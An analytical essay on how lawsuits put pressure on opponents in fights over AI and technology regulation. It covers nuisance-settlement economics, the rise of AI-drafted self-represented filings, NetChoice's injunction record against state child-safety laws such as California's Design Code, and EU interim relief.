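# Litigation as a weapon in contests over AI regulation and deployment

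## How a lawsuit creates pressure even when it may lose

Companies, governments, advocacy groups and individuals go to court over how firms build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, where they deploy them and which rules bind them. Developers sue states to block new laws, residents sue to halt projects, rival laboratories sue each other, and some companies use court powers to demand documents from their critics. The plaintiff usually wants to win. But a lawsuit has effects from the day the plaintiff files it, months or years before a judge rules, and for some plaintiffs those early effects matter more than the judgment. Strong and weak cases both have these effects, so calling litigation a weapon describes what it does to the other side, whatever the merits of the case.

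American procedure gives these effects a good deal of room, and most of the reasons lie in the order in which a case unfolds.

### The stages of a US civil case

A civil case in federal court begins when a plaintiff files a complaint against a defendant and pays a $405 fee. The complaint must state why the court has authority over the dispute, what legal theory supports the claim and what facts support it (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). A private defendant then normally has 21 days after receiving the papers to respond, and loses by default if it does nothing. The defendant therefore needs a lawyer before the plaintiff has spent much.

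Defendants often respond first with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. The judge considers, among other things, whether the alleged facts make the claim plausible and whether the plaintiff has standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A group that merely disapproves of an AI product lacks standing, while an author who alleges that a company copied her book has a much better argument for it. Both sides pay for written briefs, and the plaintiff waits, often for months, for a ruling. Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, argues that how strictly judges screen complaints should depend on the social costs of litigation.

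A plaintiff who cannot wait for a final ruling can ask for interim relief. The fastest form is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days, sometimes before hearing the other side, and which lasts only until the court can hold a hearing. A preliminary injunction stops someone from acting, for example a state from enforcing a law, until the court decides the case. To get one, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor the order. A stay pauses a case or the effect of a law or ruling. This stage is short and expensive for both sides. When a company challenges a state law, the outcome determines whether the company must comply while the case continues.

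The next stage is discovery, in which each side can compel the other, and outsiders, to hand over documents and give testimony. The party that receives a request usually pays for its own search, and a page of requests that takes one lawyer an afternoon to write can take the recipient weeks to answer. Requests to an AI company may cover training data, internal safety tests and executives' messages, while those to a small nonprofit may cover the whole staff's email.

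Few cases reach trial. Some settle, and in others the judge grants summary judgment, a decision without trial when the parties have no genuine dispute over the important facts. The loser can appeal, which commonly adds most of a year or more, and a stay can prevent the winner from enforcing the judgment in the meantime. A party can also appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, in which case both sides may have to pay for proceedings in two courts at once.

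Under the American rule, each side in a lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose, whereas the British practice is to make the loser pay the winner's costs. Some US statutes make exceptions, but in an ordinary case a defendant loses money even if it wins every motion.

### Where the pressure comes from

Legal costs hurt most when the parties are unequal. *Strategic Legal Bullying* (Orozco, 2016) describes companies that exploit the cost of the legal system to press a baseless position against a much weaker party. Delay, by contrast, favors whichever party prefers the status quo. It helps a developer facing a new rule and hurts one waiting for a building permit, even if neither side wins any money from the other.

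Investors and lenders dislike unresolved lawsuits, even ones they expect the company to win. A start-up raising money has to tell investors about a serious claim, and they may offer less or wait. A bank may hold back a construction loan while somebody challenges the project's permit. Documents that a company is forced to disclose in one case can also embarrass it or give the next plaintiff evidence. Judges can restrict who sees trade secrets, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

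Finally, a loss can set a precedent for other cases. A federal appeals court's decision binds the trial courts in its region, which usually covers several states. A company that relies on one business model and faces many potential plaintiffs may therefore pay to settle a case it would probably win, because a settlement binds only the people who sign it.

A lawsuit puts some of the same pressure on the plaintiff. A company that sues a rival opens its files to discovery and risks losing on a point of law it would rather leave unsettled. These risks do little to restrain plaintiffs unless they have a lot to hide or a lot to lose.

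### Why a defendant pays to end a weak case

The standard starting point in the economics of this bargaining is Rosenberg and Shavell's *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (1985). It describes a plaintiff who can pay $25 to file a claim that would cost the defendant $200 to defend. Taking the claim through trial would cost the plaintiff another $100, for a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000. Since that chance is worth only $10, both sides know that the plaintiff would never go through with a trial.

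The plaintiff files anyway and asks for $180. The defendant can ignore the claim and lose $1,000 by default. It can spend $200 defending itself, after which the plaintiff will drop the suit. Or it can pay the $180, which is the cheapest option. The plaintiff then clears $155 on a claim that both parties regard as nearly worthless. A suit's nuisance value is the amount the defendant will pay merely to avoid the cost of defense.

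In general terms, let *f* be the cost of filing, *b* the cost of defense, *a* the plaintiff's cost of going to trial, *p* the chance of winning and *w* the award. When *pw* is less than *a*, the plaintiff would not go to trial, but it can still collect up to *b* or *w*, whichever is smaller, and it profits from filing whenever *f* is less than that amount. When *pw* exceeds *a*, the threat of trial is real, and the plaintiff can collect up to *b + pw*, but never more than *w*. The result depends on the American rule. If the loser paid both sides' costs, a defendant who fought off the $180 demand would get its $200 back and would have no reason to settle.

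Rosenberg and Shavell note that the same logic applies to discovery, since a party that can impose a large cost on the other should be able to bargain for better terms. But their model favors the plaintiff, because it assumes that the defendant must spend its whole $200 before the plaintiff spends anything beyond the filing fee, and that there is only one lawsuit. A company that expects a hundred such claims may refuse to settle the first, even at a loss, to discourage the rest.

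Real plaintiffs also have to keep spending, so a defendant may doubt a threat to continue a suit whose costs exceed its expected award. In *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, Bebchuk (1996) argues that such a threat can be credible because the parties pay for a lawsuit over time rather than all at once.

In a hypothetical case, a plaintiff sues an AI start-up for $3 million with a one-in-ten chance of winning, so the claim is worth $300,000 on average. Taking the case through trial would cost each side $400,000. If the plaintiff had to commit the full $400,000 at the outset, it would expect to lose $100,000, and the start-up could ignore the threat. If the cost instead comes in two stages, $200,000 for discovery and then $200,000 for trial, the analysis has to start with the trial and work backward.

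Once discovery is over, each side has spent $200,000 that it can't recover. The plaintiff is willing to go on, because trial would cost it another $200,000 and the claim is worth $300,000 on average. The start-up faces $200,000 in trial costs plus an expected loss of $300,000. The plaintiff would therefore accept anything above $100,000, and the start-up would pay anything below $500,000. If they split the difference, they settle at $300,000. Both sides can foresee this on the first day. The plaintiff is willing to start because $200,000 of discovery will lead to a $300,000 settlement. The start-up would spend $200,000 on discovery and then pay $300,000, so it does better to settle immediately, and the same split again gives $300,000. The plaintiff collects the full average value of its claim before anyone takes a deposition, even though it would lose money on average by taking the suit all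 the way through trial.

Splitting the cost of a lawsuit into stages makes the plaintiff's threat credible only if the last stage costs less than the claim is worth. If a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning made the claim worth $30,000, nobody would pay $200,000 to take it to trial, and the threat to continue would lose its credibility at every earlier stage too. Bebchuk (1996), in *On Divisibility and Credibility*, shows that dividing the costs more finely may strengthen the plaintiff's position and can never weaken it. Still, this account explains the leverage of a mediocre claim better than that of a hopeless one. A threat can also be credible because the plaintiff's lawyers are already paid. The economist Rasmusen, in a survey of these theories, gives the example of in-house counsel on a flat salary. If those lawyers have nothing more valuable to do, the next motion costs the company almost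 nothing. Large technology companies employ many such lawyers.

### What a month of delay is worth

A lawsuit can save a company money by delaying a rule, even without a settlement. In a second invented example, a state rule would cost an AI developer $2 million for every month the state enforces it, and the developer sues to block it. The suit costs $3 million in legal fees and has a 10 percent chance of a final victory worth $20 million. On the outcome alone, the developer would lose $1 million on average, because a 10 percent chance of $20 million is worth $2 million.

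A court might also pause the rule for twelve months while the case proceeds, which would save the developer $24 million. If the chance of that is one in four, it is worth $6 million, and the suit goes from an average loss of $1 million to an average gain of $5 million. A chance of about 4 percent would be enough to break even, and so would a guaranteed pause of two weeks.

The one-in-four figure in this example is questionable because filing a suit does not by itself pause a rule. A court must grant a preliminary injunction or a stay, or the state must agree to hold off, and a judge who grants an injunction must first find that the plaintiff will probably win. A case with a 10 percent chance of winning should seldom secure a pause. It sometimes does, because judges decide these motions early and on a limited record, and because officials may postpone enforcement to avoid a fight. The saving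 also shrinks if the state can later collect penalties for the months of the pause. However, companies can split the legal costs. Twenty members of a trade association would pay $150,000 each, and each would keep its own savings.

The developer's calculation leaves out the state's legal costs and whatever harm the rule would have prevented. Shavell (1982), in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, showed more generally that plaintiffs count only their own legal costs, which by itself tends to produce too much litigation. Opponents of a project can make a similar calculation based on the builder's losses from delay, since a builder paying interest on idle land loses money every month that a modest lawsuit stays in court.

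### When AI makes filings cheap

Tools that draft legal documents change the costs in these models. Filing was already cheap. If AI cuts the plaintiff's cost of continuing, more threats become credible, but this adds little for a very weak claim. In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, the most a defendant would pay rises from $200 to $210. The cost of defense matters far more, because if a plaintiff can produce twice as many motions and the defendant must answer each, nuisance value rises dollar for dollar with the cost of answering. If the defendant's lawyers use the same tools, nuisance value may fall.

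No study has directly measured nuisance settlements of this kind, but researchers have counted lawsuits by people without lawyers, whom US courts call pro se litigants. Shah and Levy, doctoral students at MIT and the University of Southern California, used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits. Self-represented cases made up about 11 percent of filings for most of two decades, but 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year through 2022 to 41,490 in 2025. The 2026 count had reached 29,323 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

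Each case also involved more work. Shah and Levy matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, the court's running log of motions, responses and orders. In the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case generated 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI tools arrived. The figure for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Yet cases took no longer to resolve, and outcomes barely changed. Among cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63 percent, compared with 60 percent before, and self-represented parties still won under 1 percent. Settlements rose from about 20 percent to 23 percent. That might reflect better claims or more defendants paying just to end the case, and the data do not include settlement amounts.

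It is harder to say whether AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to the tools at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them, and Shah and Levy call their study descriptive. They also ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, some filed by lawyers and some by people without one. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1 percent of those from 2023, and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt and a retreat in federal enforcement could also have driven people to court without a lawyer, and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for the detector's accuracy did not include legal text. The single false alarm among the 800 older complaints partly answers the second objection, but the detector results cannot show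 that people who used AI would not have gone to court without it.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) offers evidence on the first. In about 2.8 million federal filings, Cohen-Sasson found a similar rise, but the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver for low income fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, the opposite of what one would expect if hardship were the main cause. He then scored 12,842 civil rights and "other statutory" complaints for traits typical of AI prose, such as even sentence length and frequent use of certain words. Among freely drafted complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, those flagged for these traits cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest.

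This result is mostly consistent with Shah and Levy's finding of stable outcomes. Flagged complaints were about a sixth of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so a gap of 7.5 points would move the overall dismissal rate by little more than one point. Cohen-Sasson's score detects a writing style but cannot confirm that anyone used AI. Many recent cases are also still open, so early dismissals are overrepresented among the finished ones.

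The share may be higher in state courts, which hear most American cases. Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of 2026 civil suits, excluding debt collection, in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 proceedings with self-represented litigants to judges in fiscal 2025–26, up from 477, though EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not link the increase to AI.

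Shah and Levy found the growth in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, and almost none in patent or securities cases, which demand long expert work. The suits that companies bring against regulators and rivals resemble patent and securities cases, so these numbers are poor evidence that AI has multiplied such suits. Shah and Levy do warn that government agencies may face opponents whose filing costs have dropped while the agencies' own response costs have not. This forecast is plausible, and an agency whose lawyers spend their time on a flood of small cases has less of it to defend a new rule.

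### Access to courts as a right

The leverage that rewards nuisance plaintiffs also helps people with good claims. Rosenberg and Shavell's paper includes a plaintiff who has a 70 percent chance of winning $300 but would spend $250 on a trial. The claim is probably right, but taking it to trial would lose money on average. The plaintiff can get a settlement only because the defendant wants to avoid $200 in defense costs. Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants bar settlement in advance to discourage nuisance suits. Sichelman replied in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits* that this would shut out legitimate plaintiffs too.

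Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, observes that individuals never pursue most of their legal claims because the barriers are too high. He thinks AI could bring far more of these claims to court, and fears that courts will then deliver less justice in each. Judges have begun to face this problem. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reported that in October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal acknowledged that AI raises questions of access to justice, but warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings.

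In the United States, the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which the Supreme Court reads to include filing lawsuits. A developer with a reasonable argument against a new rule may sue even if it would welcome a year's delay, and so may a neighborhood group that hopes a data center's lender will lose patience. Most suits that create the pressures described above are lawful in this way. Only a narrow class of baseless suits that judges call shams is unprotected.

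## Blocking a technology rule before it takes effect

A company that objects to a new state law can bring a pre-enforcement challenge, a suit against the law before the state has used it against the company. If the judge grants a preliminary injunction, the company can carry on as before while the case continues. This is safer than ignoring the law, waiting for the state to sue and then arguing that the law is unconstitutional. Few companies take that risk, because penalties grow while they wait. Under California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on how online services treat children, a negligent violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per child and an intentional one up to $7,500, according to Judge Smith's (2026) appeals court opinion in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, so a service with a million young users could owe $2.5 billion for a negligent violation.

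In recent years, most such suits against technology laws have concerned children's use of social media. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, has brought many of them. Its results are a useful guide to how challenges to state AI laws may fare, because those challenges follow the same steps and use many of the same arguments.

### Choosing the plaintiff, the court and the date

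A plaintiff that sues before a law is enforced against it still needs standing. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), it must show that it intends to do something the law seems to forbid and the Constitution arguably protects, and that the threat of enforcement is credible. A single company can describe its own product and costs in detail, but it exposes its files to discovery and publicly attaches its name to a challenge to, for example, a child-safety law. A trade association largely spares its members both problems and divides the legal costs among them. It can sue on their behalf when at least one member could have sued alone and the case does not depend on facts particular to each member.

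That last condition blocked part of NetChoice's challenge to SB 976, a California law that bars "addictive" feeds for minors without parental consent. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that NetChoice could not argue for its members that the law was unconstitutional as applied to their feeds, because the answer depended on how each feed worked. Meta, Google and TikTok sued in their own names. Users can sue as well. A student group, a minor, another individual and an advertising firm brought one of the two pre-enforcement challenges to a Texas law that the Fifth Circuit addressed (Judge Douglas, 2026).

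The suit names the official who would enforce the law, usually the state attorney general. If private citizens enforce a law through their own suits, the court may have nobody to enjoin, a problem abortion clinics faced in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021). Washington and Oregon let individuals sue under their new AI chatbot laws, according to White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*, so an injunction against either state's attorney general would leave companies still exposed to private suits.

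Challengers have limited freedom to choose a court. A suit against a state official normally belongs in a federal court in that state, and that location determines which appeals court would hear the case. Companies challenging a federal agency's rule have more choice, since they can often sue where they are based.

The plaintiff also has to choose when to file. If it sues too early, the judge may find the injury speculative, and if it waits too long, its claim of urgency looks weak. California's legislature left a long gap between the Design Code's signing on September 15, 2022, and its planned start on July 1, 2024. NetChoice's timeline of the case shows that it sued in December 2022, asked for an injunction in February 2023 and got one that September, more than nine months before the start date. In Virginia, by contrast, NetChoice filed on November 17, 2025, and won its injunction 102 days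 later, after the law's January 1 start date had passed.

Finally, the plaintiff decides whether to challenge the whole statute or single provisions. It often does both, so that the judge can grant a narrower request if the broad one fails.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

The test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to restrict Navy sonar exercises that could harm whales. The test has four factors: likely success on the merits, likely irreparable harm without the order, the balance of hardships and the public interest. The Supreme Court rejected the lower courts' view that a possibility of irreparable harm was enough. It sided with the Navy because the public interest in military training outweighed the harm the groups alleged.

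In a free-speech case, a challenger who is likely to win usually meets the other requirements for a preliminary injunction too. The Supreme Court held in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms is irreparable harm. When the government is the defendant, courts treat the balance of hardships and the public interest as one factor, and usually reason that the public gains nothing from enforcing an unconstitutional law. California did not seriously contest the other factors in the Design Code case, so Smith's panel considered only whether NetChoice was likely to win.

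A company without a speech claim has more to prove, because courts generally hold that damages can repair lost money. But states are mostly immune from damages suits in federal court, so many judges accept compliance costs as irreparable harm.

The other factors can still defeat a strong speech claim. In August 2025 the Supreme Court declined to stop Mississippi from enforcing a law on age checks and parental consent. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that under current precedent the law "is likely unconstitutional" (NetChoice, 2025), but he agreed to leave it in force because, in his view, NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms was in its favor.

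A state might also be able to punish companies for what they did while an injunction was in force if an appeals court later reverses it. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justice Stevens thought a state could do this and Justice Marshall thought it generally could not, but the Court left the question open. A cautious company may therefore comply in part even while an injunction protects it.

### The main arguments and their limits

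Challengers usually lead with a free speech argument, and its strength depends on how closely the judge examines the law. If a law regulates speech because of its content, the judge applies strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. States usually fail this test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law need only advance a substantial interest without going much further than necessary. The test is easier still for states when a law requires a business to disclose plain facts about its product. White & Case reports that federal courts in California and New York have treated two AI-related disclosure laws as rules on commercial speech.

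NetChoice argued that one definition subjected the entire Design Code to strict scrutiny. The Act covers services "likely to be accessed by children," and NetChoice said a company can apply that phrase only by looking at content, which would make every duty that depends on it content-based. The trial judge agreed in March 2025, as Covington's *District Court Enjoins Enforcement of the California Age Appropriate Design Code Act* (2025) explains. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the definition has six separate indicators and covers many businesses, including some that publish nothing expressive.

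The vagueness argument has been more successful against this law. Due process requires a statute to be clear about what it forbids, and the Design Code prohibited uses of data that are "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being or contrary to the "best interests of children." California replied that family courts apply the "best interests" phrase every day. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the panel answered that family judges decide about one child on known facts, while a company would have to predict the effect on children as a class. A legislature can often fix vagueness by writing more precisely, so a win on this ground may last only until the next session.

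Technology companies also invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state power that courts infer from Congress's authority over interstate commerce. A website or an AI model is usually the same product in every state, so one state's rule can change what people elsewhere receive. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere. A company can still argue that a law discriminates against out-of-state businesses, or that its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefit, but the justices disagreed about when judges may weigh that burden against the benefit. NetChoice kept a Commerce Clause claim in its Design Code suit, and the Ninth Circuit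 decided the 2026 appeal on other grounds.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a federal statute on the same subject. NetChoice relies on the federal children's privacy law and on Section 230, which stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what other people post. In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, read Section 230 narrowly in a case about a Georgia social media law. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that Georgia's limits on targeted ads govern what platforms themselves do with personal data, so Section 230 does not displace them. AI developers may find Section 230 even less useful, because a chatbot's text comes at least partly from the company's own system.

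### Three Supreme Court rulings that changed the odds

A challenge to a whole statute, called a facial challenge, is attractive because one victory can remove the entire law. An as-applied challenge contests only the law's constitutionality when the state uses it against a particular plaintiff's conduct. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court said that a court hearing a facial challenge to such laws must first determine which activities by which companies the law covers. The court must then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment, and it can strike down the whole law only if they substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

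NetChoice had argued mainly about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had established what the laws would do to direct messages or payment apps. The Court sent both cases back but made clear that moderating a feed can be protected expression. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supports many of the laws that NetChoice attacks, called the new burden "dizzying" in *Far From a Punt, SCOTUS's NetChoice Decision Crushes Big Tech's Big Litigation*.

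The burden is heavy largely because a plaintiff seeks a preliminary injunction before discovery, when much of the necessary information belongs to companies outside the lawsuit. In the Georgia case, NetChoice named nine services that the law covered but did not fully list its own affected members, let alone other companies. The Eleventh Circuit ruled that it could not make the comparison on that record. The trial judge had also found the phrase "commercially reasonable" age verification too vague, but the appeals court held that the judge could not raise that argument for NetChoice, which had never made it.

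*Moody* can also prolong a case for the state. Florida passed its moderation law in 2021, and a judge blocked it that year. *Facial challenge stories*, by Masnick and Gellis on the technology blog Techdirt, reports that in June 2026, after discovery, the same judge refused to rule for either side without a trial.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) made age-verification laws easier to defend. Texas required websites with a large share of sexual material to check visitors' ages. Earlier rulings had pointed to strict scrutiny, because such checks burden adults who have a right to the material. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, six votes to three. It reasoned that minors have no right to this material and that the burden on adults is incidental.

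Minors can lawfully see most speech on social media, so the decision's reasoning does not apply there straightforwardly, but states have used it anyway. When the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's parental-consent law for social media in June 2026, Masnick wrote that the approach was spreading beyond adult sites, as he had predicted. In *Netchoice stories*, Masnick and Gellis also fault most of the internet industry for staying out of the Texas case.

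*Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about injunctions against a presidential order on birthright citizenship, limits who benefits when a court blocks a policy. The Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone, and that an injunction should go no further than giving the plaintiffs complete relief. The decision left class actions available, as well as courts' separate power to set aside federal agency rules. If a trade association wins an injunction against a state technology law, the injunction may now protect only the association's members. A start-up outside the association could face enforcement while its larger competitors do not, which gives it a reason to join. An appeals court ruling still helps non-members, because it binds trial judges in later cases.

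Courts have not settled how this applies to algorithms. *Moody* expressly left aside feeds that respond only to what users do online. In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block SB 976 after Meta, Google and TikTok challenged it in their own names. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, he held that a feed predicting what a child will find interesting is not the company's protected speech. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he compared such a feed to a "mirror" of the user's interests. Other judges may disagree, but developers of AI systems that tailor their output to each user have reason to take this ruling seriously.

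### How long the Design Code has been blocked

California's legislature passed the Design Code unanimously. The law would require companies to assess a product's risks to children before launch and set strict privacy defaults. Companies would also have to estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, and avoid "dark patterns," designs that steer children into giving up data or privacy.

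The trial court blocked the whole Act on September 18, 2023. On August 16, 2024, six weeks after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that order but kept the block on the risk assessments, which would have required companies to assess and reduce children's exposure to harmful content. NetChoice amended its complaint and sought another injunction, and on March 13, 2025, the trial court blocked the whole Act again. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the second order but kept the block on the vague limits on data use and dark patterns.

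California could have enforced much of the law between the two injunctions, but according to Holland & Knight (2026), the state agreed to pause enforcement temporarily when NetChoice renewed its challenge.

Counting from the day the Act should have started gives the following periods.

| Period | Days | What the state could not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 to August 16, 2024 | 46 | The whole Act |
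| August 16, 2024, to March 13, 2025 | 209 | Risk assessments and linked provisions, by court order; the rest for as long as the state's voluntary pause lasted |
| March 13, 2025, to March 12, 2026 | 364 | The whole Act |
| From March 12, 2026 | Continuing | Risk assessments, the data-use limits and the dark-patterns rule |

The age-estimation rule and the privacy defaults spent 410 days under a court order, or up to 619 days on hold including the state's pause. These figures use the dates of the rulings, but an appeals ruling normally takes formal effect a few weeks later. In June 2026, Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy* (2026) still listed the Act as partly enjoined. If that has not changed, the delay to the risk-assessment rule passed 29 months in early December 2026. No court has yet given a final judgment on any part of the Act.

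Companies also lost the Act's grace period, which had given them 90 days to fix a violation after a warning from the attorney general. The courts blocked it along with the risk assessments, and NetChoice then argued that the rest of the Act could not stand without it. The trial judge agreed, but the Ninth Circuit was not convinced that legislators would have preferred no law to one without a grace period, and it sent the question back to the trial court. Meanwhile, the state can enforce the remaining duties without the grace period.

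Both sides called the March 2026 ruling a victory. NetChoice says that five of the six substantive provisions it challenged remain blocked: four data-use limits and the dark-patterns rule. The panel unblocked the sixth, on age estimation. NetChoice's count leaves out a seventh provision, also unblocked, that requires companies to enforce their own published policies. It also leaves out NetChoice's largest request, the block on the whole Act, which it lost.

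### NetChoice's record in court

In September 2024, just after a judge had blocked a Utah law, Pluribus News counted ten NetChoice lawsuits against new state laws since 2021, with temporary injunctions in nine. Clark repeated the figures for LexisNexis, and they still circulate, but few appeals courts had applied *Moody* at the time of the count.

NetChoice has sued much more often since, filing ten cases in 2025 alone. On November 13, 2026, it sued New York over a law that requires warning labels on websites (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). Its website listed 27 cases at the time, but the list omits at least two others, one over a Maryland tax law and one against a federal consumer agency.

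In at least 17 of the 27 listed cases, a court has at some point blocked all or part of the law. These are the nine cases in the early tally and eight later ones. Two of the eight are from California, where courts blocked an online marketplace law and one part of SB 976, the limit on displaying "like" counts. The other six concern laws in Arkansas, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana and Virginia. Some of the remaining ten cases are too recent for a ruling. In others, NetChoice has made less progress. A Maryland judge let its suit go forward without blocking the law, and South Carolina faced no injunction as of June 2026.

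Appeals have gone worse. Leaving aside the 2021 Florida and Texas laws at issue in *Moody*, higher courts have undone or suspended all or most of an injunction in at least five of the 17:

- **California's Design Code:** the Ninth Circuit cut back both injunctions.
- **Mississippi:** the Fifth Circuit vacated the first injunction in April 2025 and ordered a new analysis under *Moody*, according to Mealey's' *5th Circuit Vacates Injunction That Halted Law Regulating Minors’ Internet Access* (2025). It later suspended a second one.
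- **Ohio:** the Sixth Circuit restored the law on June 18, 2026, in a decision covered by ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026).
- **Florida:** the Eleventh Circuit reversed the injunction against the state's 2024 law, as Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports.
- **Georgia:** the same court reversed that injunction on October 15, 2026.

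NetChoice has won some appeals. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit kept the central requirement of a 2023 Texas law blocked, according to NetChoice's *Litigation Center*. A month later the Sixth Circuit revived NetChoice's attempt to block a Tennessee law after a trial judge had refused to block it, as MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026) reports.

An injunction that fails on appeal can still delay a law for a long time. A judge first blocked Ohio's law in January 2024. The Sixth Circuit later ruled for the state but put that ruling on hold while NetChoice goes to the Supreme Court, and in October 2026 the group was still preparing its petition, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). The delay is approaching three years. Georgia's law was delayed by more than fifteen months. Florida's injunction lasted less than six months because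 the Eleventh Circuit granted a stay long before it decided the appeal. A state that wants to limit delay should put as much effort into its request for a stay as into the appeal.

### Obstruction, or unconstitutional laws?

Supporters of these laws see the record as a campaign of obstruction. On the day of the 2026 Design Code ruling, EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) called it the court's third rebuke of NetChoice's overbroad tactics. Johnson, who advises the advocacy group Common Sense Media and filed a brief for California's side, says in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) that the court has largely rejected the attacks on two of the state's main child-safety laws. Smith gives them some support, observing in the opinion that NetChoice has been through many such cases and is "presumably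 aware of the expectations for a facial challenge."

NetChoice and its allies blame legislatures that keep passing laws the First Amendment forbids. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California’s Kids Code Once Again* describes the same ruling as a defeat for most of an unconstitutional law, complicated by procedure. Arkansas fits this account. A federal court permanently struck down the state's age-verification law in March 2025, and in April 2026 a judge blocked what Law360's *NetChoice v. Griffin et al* calls its second attempt. Judges also granted NetChoice permanent injunctions in Ohio, Louisiana and Maryland in 2025, although the Sixth Circuit has since reversed the Ohio one.

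The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* takes a position between these camps that fits the Design Code rulings better than either of theirs. It welcomes the 2024 ruling against provisions that pushed companies to censor "harmful" content and stresses that ordinary privacy rules often survive.

The reversals are weaker evidence of obstruction than they appear, because the appeals courts in California, Georgia and Mississippi faulted the record or the analysis and left open whether the laws are valid. The injunctions are similarly weak evidence against the legislatures, since most were early predictions about the merits and several predate *Moody*. NetChoice's conduct after *Moody* is stronger evidence. It had added as-applied claims to its Design Code suit by October 2024, yet its new motion first challenged the entire Act. That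 challenge offered the widest possible block and had a real chance of success, since the trial judge accepted it. The record suggests that NetChoice has serious claims but prefers the remedy that causes the most delay, and that legislatures have given it many grounds to sue.

### Why European challenges rarely stop a rule

Companies also challenge technology rules in the European Union, but they usually have to comply while the case is pending. A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul an EU act under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, generally within two months. Under Article 278, filing the action does not suspend the act. To get interim measures, the company must show a plausible case, a balance of interests in its favor, and urgency, meaning a risk of serious and irreparable harm. Judges rarely accept financial loss as irreparable.

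ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to block the application of the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers." It challenged its designation in November 2023 and asked the court to suspend it, arguing that compliance could expose confidential information about how TikTok profiles users. In February 2024 the court's president refused, because ByteDance had not shown that such disclosure was likely or would cause serious and irreparable harm. ByteDance's duties took effect in March, and the court dismissed the main case in July after an expedited procedure.

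Amazon briefly did better under the Digital Services Act, which gives the largest platforms extra duties to manage risks and explain their systems. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty to publish a searchable archive of advertisements, but refused to suspend its duty to offer recommendations without profiling. Six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed the suspension. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious harm but gave more weight to the public interest in having the law work on time. Under *Winter*, an American judge weighs the same interests, but usually sides with the company if the rule probably violates the Constitution.

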